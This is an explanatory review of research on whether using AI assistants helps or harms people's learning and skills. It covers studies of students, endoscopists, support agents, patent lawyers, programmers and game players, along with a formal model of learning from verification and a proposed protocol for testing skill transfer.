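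This estimate compares how scores changed among students who started using AI with how they changed over the same months among students who never did. It assumes that the two groups' scores would have followed parallel trends if nobody had used AI. Their scores were nearly identical until the month when the users reported starting, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. For example, a student who loses interest in school might start using AI and stop studying in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues reply that a fall of 20% within six months is extremely rare among students who do not use AI, and they found only five cases.

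That reply also shows that the loss is extraordinarily large. A loss of 20% corresponds to 1.4 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the distribution to below about 92% of students. The figure is so high partly because averaging marks over seven to nine subjects makes students look more alike, which shrinks the SD. Measured against the spread within single subjects, the loss is about half as large, at 0.7 SD. The estimated loss in the Turkish experiment is similar as a percentage (17%), because scores there were low, but it was only about 0.2 SD.

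Another weakness is that students reported in June 2025 when they had first used AI, which for some was more than two years earlier. Their teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps, but the researchers could not see whether they did. Scores did not begin to fall before the reported month, as they should have if many students had given dates that were too late. Dates that were too early would make the decline look more gradual than it was.

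Students also took entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years of material. The average loss among AI users was only about 7%, but among those who had started at least two years earlier it was 24% on the high school exam and 18% on the college exam. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short studies underestimate the harm. That is plausible, because a student who has used AI for six months learned most of the exam material without it.

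However, the evidence from the entrance exams is weaker than the evidence from the monthly exams. Each student took an entrance exam only once or twice, so the researchers could not check whether scores had followed parallel trends beforehand. The estimates for two years of use also depend on students who started by mid-2023, when few others in the county were using AI. These early users may have been unusual in ways that affected their later results.

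These students' losses grew over two years while they were still using AI for homework, so each month could add material that they had not properly learned. That is different from a gap that grows after people stop using AI. The losses were concentrated among the roughly four in five users who finished their homework much faster than other students. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little, which again suggests that lost study time accounts for much of the harm. The records don't show how quickly students would catch up if they went back to doing their own homework.

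## Professional work: performance when the AI is switched off

Students who rely on AI may never learn a skill, and experienced workers can lose one they already have. Bainbridge was worried about both problems. Researchers can detect a loss only if they know how well people did before they had the AI. For novices, they need a comparison group that learned the job without AI to detect a gain.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

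During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tracked this rate for 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

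In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the system.

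The share of examinations in which doctors working without AI found growths fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) amounts to about one fewer patient in every 17.

The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, even though a randomised trial determined the dates on which the AI was on. All the earlier examinations took place before the clinics had AI and all the later ones after it was introduced, and no clinic continued without AI for comparison. Anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the drop.

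### Different patients and busier clinics

Budzyń and colleagues list most of the possible alternative explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Growths are more common in older people and in men, so the age difference would lower the detection rate and the sex difference would raise it. Adjusting for sex and for being over or under 60 made almost no difference to the result. Age alone is an unlikely explanation. Doctors found growths in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points to produce a 6-point drop.

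Workload is harder to rule out as an explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busy doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Patients from the waiting list may also have differed from earlier patients in ways that age and sex don't capture. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

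Another reason for caution is that doctors found growths in a smaller share of examinations with AI (25.3%) than they had before AI was introduced (28.4%), though this difference could be chance. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own performance had declined and that AI made up for only part of the decline. But busier clinics, or patients with fewer growths, would also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

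The drop also varied widely between clinics. The table shows detection rates without AI, and the later rates are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Clinic | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 points |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 points |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 points |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 points |

Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean. That might explain the larger drops there, but not why the average for all four clinics fell. The result also depends heavily on a few doctors. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance.

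### Lost skill or less attention?

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may still have been able to find growths as well as before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes moved less across the image when they had AI. Doctors used to waiting for a mark on the screen may keep searching less widely when the AI is off.

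The doctors' long experience makes a lapse in attention more plausible than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors with this much experience were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months for reasons other than AI. By the same argument, using AI on some days for a few months is unlikely to have erased their skills. A lapse in attention might disappear after a reminder or a week without AI, but the study did not test this.

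In a letter published under the same title as the paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the drop as *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and focus more on others, such as examining blind spots or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI off. The idea is reasonable, but the study did not measure whether doctors had improved at anything else. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but the interval is also consistent with a rise or fall of about half.

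In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the researchers say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions. They call for rigorous trials that attend closely to the comparison group and to changes over time. Lenharo (2026) goes further in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, writing that the study shows how quickly AI can erode human abilities. By contrast, a commentary on work by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that work "a reassuring signal" about colonoscopy with AI.

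Older technology provides a clearer example of forgetting. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had spent more than a decade using an automated system that did not involve AI. When they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. This suggests that skills can fade after years without practice, but not that they fade within three months.

### What an outage can show about learning

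Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at one company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% or more, while the most experienced gained little. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that agents kept some of their gains when outages left them without suggestions.

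An AI outage works as a test because support agents don't choose when it happens and customers keep writing in. It also measures people doing their real job, which few laboratory tests do. But comparing an agent's work during an outage with their work before they had the AI can't isolate the AI's effect, because agents also learn from ordinary experience.

Suppose an agent resolved 2.0 problems an hour before getting the AI, 2.4 with it and 2.2 during an outage. Over the same months, similar agents without the AI improved from 2.0 to 2.1. The first agent improved by 0.2, but 0.1 of that would probably have come with experience anyway, so the lasting effect of the AI is 0.1. If the agent had resolved only 2.05 an hour during the outage, they would still have improved, but they would have learned less from working with the AI than similar agents learned without it.

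This kind of test has several weaknesses. An outage may come at an unusually busy time or affect other software too. Agents may put off difficult cases until the AI returns, or paste in replies they saved earlier. According to notes on *Generative AI at work*, the paper about these agents, the AI reduced resignations among newer staff, so those still there during an outage may differ from those in a group without AI. Because the agents had used the AI until the outage began, the test shows what they had learned by then, not how much they would remember after months without it.

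The agents' gains still plausibly reflect learning, because the suggested replies drew on data from the most productive workers. A novice could see how a good agent calms an angry customer, use the same approach and watch the customer's reaction. Tsipursky points out that nobody randomly varied these steps, so it is uncertain which of them matters.

### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers, reports a randomised experiment testing whether using AI at work improves people's judgement. The most detailed account outside the paper is a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*.

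The researchers randomly assigned 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms to three months with an AI writing tool (90 people) or without one (43). The tool could rewrite or add sentences, criticise a draft and look for inconsistencies. After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent application for an imaginary invention, and only the first group could use AI. Everyone then reviewed a flawed draft without AI, correcting it and commenting on its strengths and weaknesses. A reviewer should, for example, catch words such as "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent protects. Two lawyers from another firm scored each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

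| Task | Lawyers without AI | Lawyers with AI | Average advantage of the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting after 10 days, AI allowed | 35 | 70 | 0.34 SD |
| Drafting after 90 days, AI allowed | 31 | 67 | 0.38 SD |
| Reviewing after 90 days, no AI for anyone | 29 | 62 | 0.32 SD |

The figure for reviewing comes from The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). Lawyers with at least seven years of experience did 0.45 SD better on the review if they had spent the three months with AI. Less experienced lawyers had gained the most while using AI but showed no average gain without it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that this group had more strong results and more weak ones. Autor told Fortune that young professionals "need to beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

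That advice is sensible, but this experiment does little to support it, because only 24 junior lawyers completed the review and only seven of them had worked without AI. A rough calculation from the group sizes alone gives a margin of error of about 0.9 SD either way, so junior lawyers could have gained or lost as much as their seniors gained without the experiment detecting it. The experiment is therefore evidence that senior lawyers improved, but not that they improved more than junior ones. The wider spread of junior scores is also uncertain, since seven people are too few to show clearly how much scores normally vary.

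The gain among senior lawyers has other possible explanations. According to Park, the second drafting task and the review shared a four-hour limit, so lawyers who drafted faster with AI would have had more time and energy left for the review. The flawed draft also came from an AI, so lawyers who had spent three months correcting AI-written text may have become familiar with its typical mistakes, a useful skill but narrower than legal judgement.

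*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the experiment's registered plan, included reviewing in both rounds, but the reported results include a review only at the end. They therefore show how the two groups differed afterwards, but not whether anyone's reviewing got better or worse over the three months. Dropout is less of a concern than in many of the student experiments, because 69% of the AI group and 67% of the other group completed the review. However, Google funded the experiment, and the participating firms already drafted patents for Google (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*).

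A smaller experiment suggests that beginners in law can benefit from AI. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz asked about 100 law students to combine legal materials, apply the rules and revise their analysis. Some used AI from the start, while others had it only for the final edit, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Schwarcz says in the podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that those who used it early did better later on, even after losing it. If the later tasks used the same legal materials, these students may have understood those materials better without becoming better at legal reasoning in general.

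### Adults with less education

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested a much broader group. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Participants had to work out the cause from several documents and write a reply with a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, and without AI, everyone explained the cause and answered questions about the details.

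With AI, people with less education scored 1.24 SD higher than similar people without it, and people with more education scored 0.83 SD higher. On the questions without AI, the less educated group still scored 0.17 SD higher than similar people who had never had it. The more educated group's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. Neither group did worse for having used AI, unlike the people who practised fractions with GPT-5.

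The results may differ because people in the fraction experiments had to solve problems again, while these participants only had to explain a problem they had just worked on. Someone who had read the AI's diagnosis could repeat it. Cruces and colleagues treat the follow-up as a check on whether people had merely handed the task to the AI, not as a general test of skill. A second business problem with a different cause would have shown whether people had become better at finding causes.

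Among people with the AI, those who used it heavily wrote good replies even if they put little time and effort into the task. Only those who used it heavily and also put in sustained effort did much better on the later questions. But people chose how hard to work, so this doesn't show that the effort caused the difference.

### Expertise, time and what people practised

The table compares the main studies. The study of doctors compares their performance with their own earlier performance, while the experiments compare people who had AI with people who did not.

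| People | Experience | Use of AI before the test | What the AI supplied | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors | High | About three months, on some days | Marks on the screen | 6 points lower than before |
| Support agents | Mixed, with the largest assisted gains among novices | Everyday work until an outage | Complete replies to customers | Kept some of the gain |
| Senior patent lawyers | At least seven years | About three months | Text and criticism of drafts | 0.45 SD higher |
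| Junior patent lawyers | Under seven years | About three months | Text and criticism of drafts | No average gain, very uncertain |
| Less educated adults | No special training needed | One task in a session of about 21 minutes | Help with one business problem | 0.17 SD higher on the same problem |

After both groups had used AI for about three months, the experienced doctors did worse and the senior lawyers did better, so neither experience nor length of use predicts the outcome by itself. The gain after a single short task in Argentina is weak evidence of how quickly people build a skill, because the test was about the same problem as the task.

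A better explanation is whether the AI shows a method worth copying. An agent can adapt a suggested reply for the next customer. A mark on a screen shows where a growth may be but not how to search for one. It could still teach a beginner what growths look like, much as trainees learned from an AI that outlined growths in lung scans. Doctors with decades of experience already know what growths look like, so they had little to learn from the marks and could lose their habit of searching carefully.

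The patent lawyers all had the same tool, so its output can't explain any difference between senior and junior lawyers. Autor and his colleagues suggest that people may need basic expertise before they can turn AI help into lasting ability. A junior lawyer who can't tell a good sentence from a dangerous one may copy both. But the least skilled support agents seem to have learned from AI, perhaps because customers' reactions quickly show whether a reply worked. A patent lawyer may wait years to find out that a claim was badly worded.

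The results also depend on whether the test covers the part of the job that people kept practising. Researchers tested the doctors without the AI on searching, some of which it had been doing for them. The lawyers had used the AI for some of their writing and judged what it produced, and their final test was to judge a draft. None of the lawyers who had used the AI had to draft without it at the end of the three months, so a loss of drafting skill would not have shown up.

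## What people did while assisted: copying, asking and checking

Many of the conflicting results would make sense if people mainly retain what they work out for themselves. They would then learn little from copying an AI's answers but could learn a good deal from using the same AI to test their own ideas. Some researchers have looked for this pattern in records of how people used an AI. Others have controlled how easily people could get answers from it, which gives better evidence about causes.

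### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software developers to complete two coding tasks with or without an AI assistant. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, the Python library the tasks required. The assistant could see their code and would write the correct solution if they asked. The developers knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

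Everyone took the quiz without AI a few minutes later. Developers who had used the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD (p = .01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group had finished the task, which took about 25 minutes, about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI group's quiz scores were 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms, though Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, describes them as 17% lower.

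The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | Developers | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
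| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Shen and Tamkin conclude that the top three patterns in the table preserve learning. The 12 developers who used them averaged 69%, about the same as the developers without AI. But this compares the higher-scoring half of the AI users with everyone in the other group, including its lowest scorers. Each pattern also has so few people that a difference of one or two could change the order of the table.

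Developers without AI ran into more errors, including errors with the Trio concepts that the quiz covered. The researchers suspect that fixing these errors taught the developers to debug. That fits the size of the gap on debugging questions, but the experiment did not vary how many errors people had to fix.

### Thinking aloud in two board games

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied what people typed to an AI while playing Connect Four or Othello. In Othello, players turn over the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own, and the player with more of the 64 discs at the end wins. Participants finished one partly played game with a GPT-5.5 assistant, then played similar positions alone. The researchers told the assistant to act as a coach but to give answers on request, and they supplied it with the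 best next move so that its advice would be sound.

Language models then labelled each message. A message counted as *thinking aloud* if the person stated some reasoning or a move they were considering, and as a *solution request* if they asked which move to make. Among the 139 people who played Connect Four, those who later did well alone had thought aloud more often. The pattern was clearer among the 111 who played Othello.

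| Share of a player's messages | Correlation with discs while using AI | Correlation with discs alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| Asking for the move | 0.38 | −0.22 |

Players who asked the AI for moves tended to play better while they had it and worse once they lost it. Players who did better in the assisted game also tended to do worse in the later games (a correlation of −0.31).

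One player asked where to go, then typed "now?" four times. The conversation lasted 68 seconds, and the player won narrowly with 33 discs but averaged only 24 alone. Another player proposed a move because it would capture the most discs. The assistant warned that it would give White a corner, the player replied that White could not take that corner, and the assistant pointed out a diagonal line. The player had not realised that diagonals counted, and the assistant could correct this mistake only because the player had stated it. This player averaged 36 discs alone, the joint best result in the study.

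Thinking aloud does not always lead to this kind of exchange. Messages such as "Is a7 good?" count as thinking aloud because they name a move, but the assistant usually answered them much as it answered requests for the move.

### Why people's choices make cause hard to establish

In both studies, people chose how to use the AI. Someone who understands the board has more thoughts to share, and someone who is lost is more likely to ask for the move. These differences could produce the same correlations even if thinking aloud taught nobody anything. Differences in interest could too, since they might affect whether students have ChatGPT explain ideas or write their essays.

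Li and colleagues tried to adjust for skill using three measures taken before people had the AI: whether their first move was the best one, how confident they were in it and how they rated their own ability. The adjustment made almost no difference. However, the measures barely predicted later results even among people who never used AI, so they probably missed most of the skill that mattered.

Another 100 people played all the Othello positions without AI. On average, AI users finished the later games only 0.25 discs ahead of this group (95% interval −0.58 to 1.09). Those who had thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages finished 1.78 discs ahead, which Li and colleagues describe as a gain over playing without AI. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between developers. The group without AI surely included thoughtful players too, but they had no assistant to think aloud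 to, so Li and colleagues could not identify them.

The researchers established one causal link, which is that the way people ask affects the help they get. Rewriting players' messages as direct requests made the assistant give more direct answers, and rewriting them as questions about the previous move made it describe the board more. Whether the way people ask also affects how they play later is still unknown.

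In a study of 52,000 online chess players, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert found that stronger players asked for AI feedback more often. Simply comparing players who asked often with those who rarely did would therefore overstate the AI's benefit, because the frequent users were already more skilled. Players also sought feedback more after successes than after failures, although it was feedback on failures that improved their later play.

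One way around this problem is to change how many points are deducted for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people put six objects in order using logical clues. A solved puzzle earned one point. During the middle 20 minutes, one randomly chosen group could give up 0.1 points to see where one object belonged, another could do so for 0.18 points, and a third had no help.

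People with cheap help asked for it 6.7 times on average, and people with expensive help asked 3.3 times. By the final test without AI, the group without help had improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66 and the group with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if easy answers displace practice, but the evidence is weak. The 0.63 difference between no help and cheap help has an interval of roughly −0.3 to 1.6, which includes zero. The groups were also about equally accurate on the final test, though the cheap-help group was slower.

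### A button for the best chess move

The strongest evidence that easy answers reduce learning comes from a 12-week experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the participants were 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger.

The players practised against a chess program. At critical points, the program alerted everyone that the position contained an opportunity but did not show them the move. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or revealed it with an explanation. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the only difference was that a randomly chosen group also had a button they could press at any time to see the best move.

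Knowledge at Wharton reports that players with the button improved by 30% over the 12 weeks, while players without it improved by 64%. Because the researchers decided who got the button, this difference can't be due to better players choosing a better way to use the AI, as the results for developers and Othello players could be.

Players with the button did better in practice games at first, but the others eventually caught up. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, written by one of the researchers, reports that the button group's requests rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last. These players knew that relying on the button was bad for their learning. When the researchers asked what training they would prefer in future, 40% of the group chose no tips at all, the most popular choice, according to Glessmer.

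Players with the button also completed 24% fewer practice games, so missing the chance to work out moves explains only part of their smaller improvement. If improvement were proportional to games played, 24% fewer games would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%, which would account for 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The true share is probably smaller, because players usually learn less from the last games in a long course of practice than from the first.

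The researchers also found that the button did the most harm when players used it on problems that were hard but within their reach. It made little difference on problems that were trivial or far too hard. This pattern is consistent with people learning by working things out, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because players chose when to press the button.

The experiment does not show that AI made anyone worse at chess than they would have been without it. Both groups improved more than club members who did not take part, although those members may have been less keen. The players without the button also had plenty of help from AI, but in a form that left them to find the move first.

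### Unlimited help that did no harm

Other experiments that controlled access to AI had different results. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 students had 25 minutes to study an economics text. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some had it only after reading alone for ten minutes, and some never had it. The researchers expected the group that read alone first to learn the most.

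On a test immediately afterwards, students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than students without it, and 0.21 SD higher than students who had to wait for access (p = .066). Students who had to wait sent many long messages as soon as they got access, while those who had it from the start used it gradually as they read.

Students in this experiment had little opportunity to skip the work. They had no problems to solve or essays to hand in, so the tutor could only help them understand the text, and they could not finish early. By contrast, a chess player who can get AI advice by pressing a button can complete the task without thinking. This difference suggests that unlimited access is most harmful when people can use the AI's answer in place of their own work, though the two studies also differed in length, subject and age group.

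An earlier experiment, reported in *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), used a game in which players had to intercept moving targets before they escaped, and an AI suggested what to do. The researchers varied when players had this help and found that it neither harmed nor improved their learning. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but the result counts against any general rule that AI suggestions stop people learning.

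### How a check might become a lasting skill

Trattner's Verification Learning Theory, published in October 2026, expresses in equations the idea that people learn from their own checks. It applies when people judge whether evidence supports a claim, with an AI's answer available, and then read a correct explanation from another source. In the sports drink example, the explanation would give the rule that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied.

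The theory links three things: how reliable people think the AI is, how likely they are to check, and how much each check strengthens their memory of the rule. Perceived reliability, r, combines what people have heard about the AI with what they have seen:

r = (κr₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here r₀ is the stated reliability, n is how many of the AI's answers the person has seen, and m is how many of those were right. The stated reliability has the same weight as κ observed answers.

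The chance of a check, q, falls as perceived reliability rises. The theory does not fix the exact relationship, but the simulations use

q = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = a + b(1 − r) + c − ℓ.

The parameter a sets how often people check an AI they believe is always right, and b sets how much more they check when they doubt it. People also check more if they are confident in their own judgement (c) and less if checking takes more effort (ℓ).

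The strength of a rule in memory, A, depends on its strength before practice, β, and on a trace left by each practice claim:

A = ln(e^β + Σ w t^−d)

In this sum, t is the time since each claim and d is how fast its trace fades. The weight w is 1 if the person made a check, even if they got the wrong answer, and a small fraction, ε, if they only read the explanation. The fading rate is d = α + δe^A, where A is the rule's strength just before the new trace. A new trace therefore fades faster when the rule is still fresh, which is why the effects of spaced practice last longer in the model than those of practice all at once.

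Finally, the chance of recognising that a new claim calls for the rule is

π = 1 / (1 + e^−y), where y = (A − τ) / σ.

Here τ is a threshold and σ is the amount of random variation.

Suppose two people use the same AI, which is always right. One is told this, and the other is told that it is wrong 20% of the time. The second person gives that figure the weight of ten answers, so their r starts at 0.8. With a = −2, b = 10 and both c and ℓ at zero, the first person has a 12% chance of checking the first claim and the second has a 50% chance. After ten right answers, the second person's r has risen to (8 + 10) / 20 = 0.9, and their chance of checking has fallen to 27%.

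To estimate what they remember of that first claim 90 days later, the model counts time between practice sessions at a reduced rate, here 5%, so 90 days become 388,800 seconds. With β = −3 and both α and δ at 0.2, the trace from a check still adds 0.067 to the sum, which raises the rule's strength from −3 to −2.15. Reading the explanation without a check, with ε = 0.1, raises it only to −2.87.

If τ is −2 and σ is 0.5, the chance of recognising the rule is 43% after a check and 15% after only reading, compared with 12% before practice. Allowing for how likely each person was to check, the chance is 18% for the one who believed the AI was always right and 29% for the one who had doubts. All these values are within the ranges Trattner used in simulations, but they are assumptions, not measurements of real people.

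### When a more reliable AI should teach less

The theory predicts that an AI that is always right can teach people less than one that makes mistakes, because people stop checking it. Trattner calls this the *accuracy paradox*. People should also learn more if they merely believe that the AI makes mistakes. The table extends the example to 24 practice claims and gives typical results from simulations of a test taken without AI 90 days after practice.

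| Practice | Checks in the example | Share of claims checked in the simulations | Later accuracy compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI always right, and people know it | 2.9 of 24 | 16% | – |
| AI always right, but people hear that it errs | 6.8 of 24 | 40% | +2.4 points |
| AI errs as often as people hear | About 12 of 24 | 57% | +3.6 points |
| AI always right, but the question requires a check | 24 of 24 | 100% | +5.8 points |

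The question in the last row is which change to the evidence would change the right answer. For the sports drink, the correct choice would be to run the trial in adults who rarely exercise. Someone who copies the AI's answer that the evidence is insufficient still has to work this out.

The paradox should disappear with questions like this, because everyone who answers seriously has to make the check, however reliable the AI is or seems. The theory assumes that a check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it, which may be wrong. People who distrust an AI might check more thoroughly or read the explanation more closely, in which case a less reliable AI would still have a small advantage.

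The paradox should also vanish if reading an explanation teaches as much as checking. When Trattner raised ε to 0.6, the advantage of an AI that makes mistakes fell from 3.6 points to 0.5. If seeing the AI fail halved what people took in from later explanations, the AI that was always right taught more than the one that made mistakes in 24% of the simulations.

Nobody has yet tested these predictions on people. The simulations show only what follows from their assumptions, which determined the direction of each advantage. The tissue experiments do not test the theory either, because it applies only to practice with correct explanations, and participants received none. People warned about the AI's mistakes tended to do better afterwards, but that AI repeated one mistake, so the warning may only have kept them from adopting it. The theory is no argument for giving people a worse AI when they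 practise without correct explanations.

The model also does not explain how people choose a rule when an unfamiliar claim could suggest several, which was a large part of the problem Ana and Ben faced with the reading app. It takes the relevant rule as given and calculates whether the person's memory of that rule is strong enough.

### Learning from examples

The main alternative to the idea that people learn by working things out is that they can learn from seeing good work. Decades of research on *worked examples*, which show a problem with its full solution, have found that novices learn well from them. A beginner may not know enough to attempt a check, and may learn more from studying a solution than from struggling without one. Trattner accepts that a low value of ε is least plausible for novices.

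Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found this kind of learning with AI. People who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, although they spent less time, typed less and felt they had made less effort. In a second experiment, people who were only shown an AI-written letter, which they could not edit, did as well as those who used the tool. The benefit seems to have come from seeing an example, and the same may be true of the people who learned to recognise architectural styles from labelled photographs.

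This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people keep only what they work out themselves, but thinking still matters. Learners get most from worked examples when they explain the steps to themselves. One person reading a solution may ask why each step follows, while another only looks for the answer. A cover letter may also be unusually easy to learn from because its structure and tone are visible on the page, whereas seeing the best chess move does not show someone how to find the next one.

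More effort does not always mean more learning. The developers who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code took longest, at 31 minutes, and had the lowest scores. One Othello player sent the assistant ten messages, several asking how certain it was or whether it had considered other outcomes. This player won the assisted game with 41 discs but averaged 26 alone. Under Trattner's theory, a task that takes longer without making people apply the rule should teach them no more about it.

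## How to test whether assisted judgement carries over to new cases

Ana and Ben gave the same answer about the sports drink, and watching them work would not show which of them could later judge the reading app. To find out, someone has to test them later, without the assistant, on the reading app or a similar claim. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner describes how to run this test with groups of people who check claims. Most of his protocol would work just as well for diagnosis, mathematics or programming.

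### Four ways to practise

Everyone begins by judging some claims without AI. The researchers then randomly assign people to one of four groups.

| Group | What people do |
|---|---|
| Answer-first AI | See the AI's verdict and explanation, then judge the claim |
| Evidence-first AI | See the evidence and judge the claim, then see the same verdict and explanation |
| Practice without AI | Check similar claims using the same sources, but no AI |
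| No extra practice | Spend the same time on something unrelated |

After one or two weeks, everyone judges new claims without AI. The groups that practised must get equivalent information about the right answers. Otherwise, a difference between them might come from the feedback rather than the AI.

Comparing the two AI groups shows which design leaves people better prepared, but not why. People in the evidence-first group see the verdict later, commit to an answer, and probably work harder. Researchers would have to vary these factors separately to find out which of them matters.

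Researchers also need to define "without AI". On the final test, people might have web search, a set of evidence cards, or nothing, and each version tests a different ability. For example, if people in the four-week news study had learned to look for other reports, only a test with web search could have shown it.

A test after a week or two cannot show what people retain after months. Longer tests are possible. Trattner's theory paper cites studies in which people who learned rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, from school lessons or a podcast, still benefited a year later. But each extra test before the final one also gives people practice, as in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments.

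### What practice changed and what the tool adds

Trattner defines two measures. The *Epistemic Transfer Effect* (ETE) is the difference that earlier practice makes to later judgements of new claims without AI. Let Y(c) be a person's accuracy on the delayed test after one kind of practice, c, and Y(k) their accuracy if they had done a comparison activity, k. Then

ETE = average of [Y(c) − Y(k)].

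Nobody can do both and forget one of them, so researchers estimate the average by comparing randomly assigned groups.

*Tool-Removal Cost* (TRC) is the difference that having the AI makes now to people who have already practised with it:

TRC = average of [Y(c, with AI) − Y(c, without AI)].

The name TRC is a little misleading, as Trattner acknowledges. A high TRC doesn't mean that people have lost any skill, because a very good tool will improve the answers even of people who have learned a great deal. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues likewise note that a drop in performance when a useful resource is removed may mean only that the resource is missing. Yan and colleagues mention an experiment in which undergraduates gave each other better feedback with AI. The improvement shrank when they lost the AI, but that alone doesn't show that it harmed them.

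Trattner's invented example shows that the measured benefit of practice with AI depends on the comparison group. In the example, people get 70% right on the delayed test after practice with AI, 70% after practice without AI and 60% after no extra practice. Having the AI adds 20 percentage points.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ETE against practice without AI | 70 − 70 | 0 points |
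| ETE against no extra practice | 70 − 60 | +10 points |
| TRC | Given in the example | 20 points |

How much people learned from practising with the AI depends on the comparison. They later scored 10 points higher than people who had not practised, but no higher than people who had practised without it. The first comparison is relevant to a library offering the AI to people who would otherwise do nothing, and the second to a teacher choosing between AI and ordinary exercises. Trattner calls a benefit now with an equal result later *verification on loan*, but only in relation to a named alternative. Here the term applies to the AI's extra help compared with ordinary practice, although people still learned something.

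Neither comparison shows whether anybody lost a skill. That would take a fair comparison with people's own earlier performance as well.

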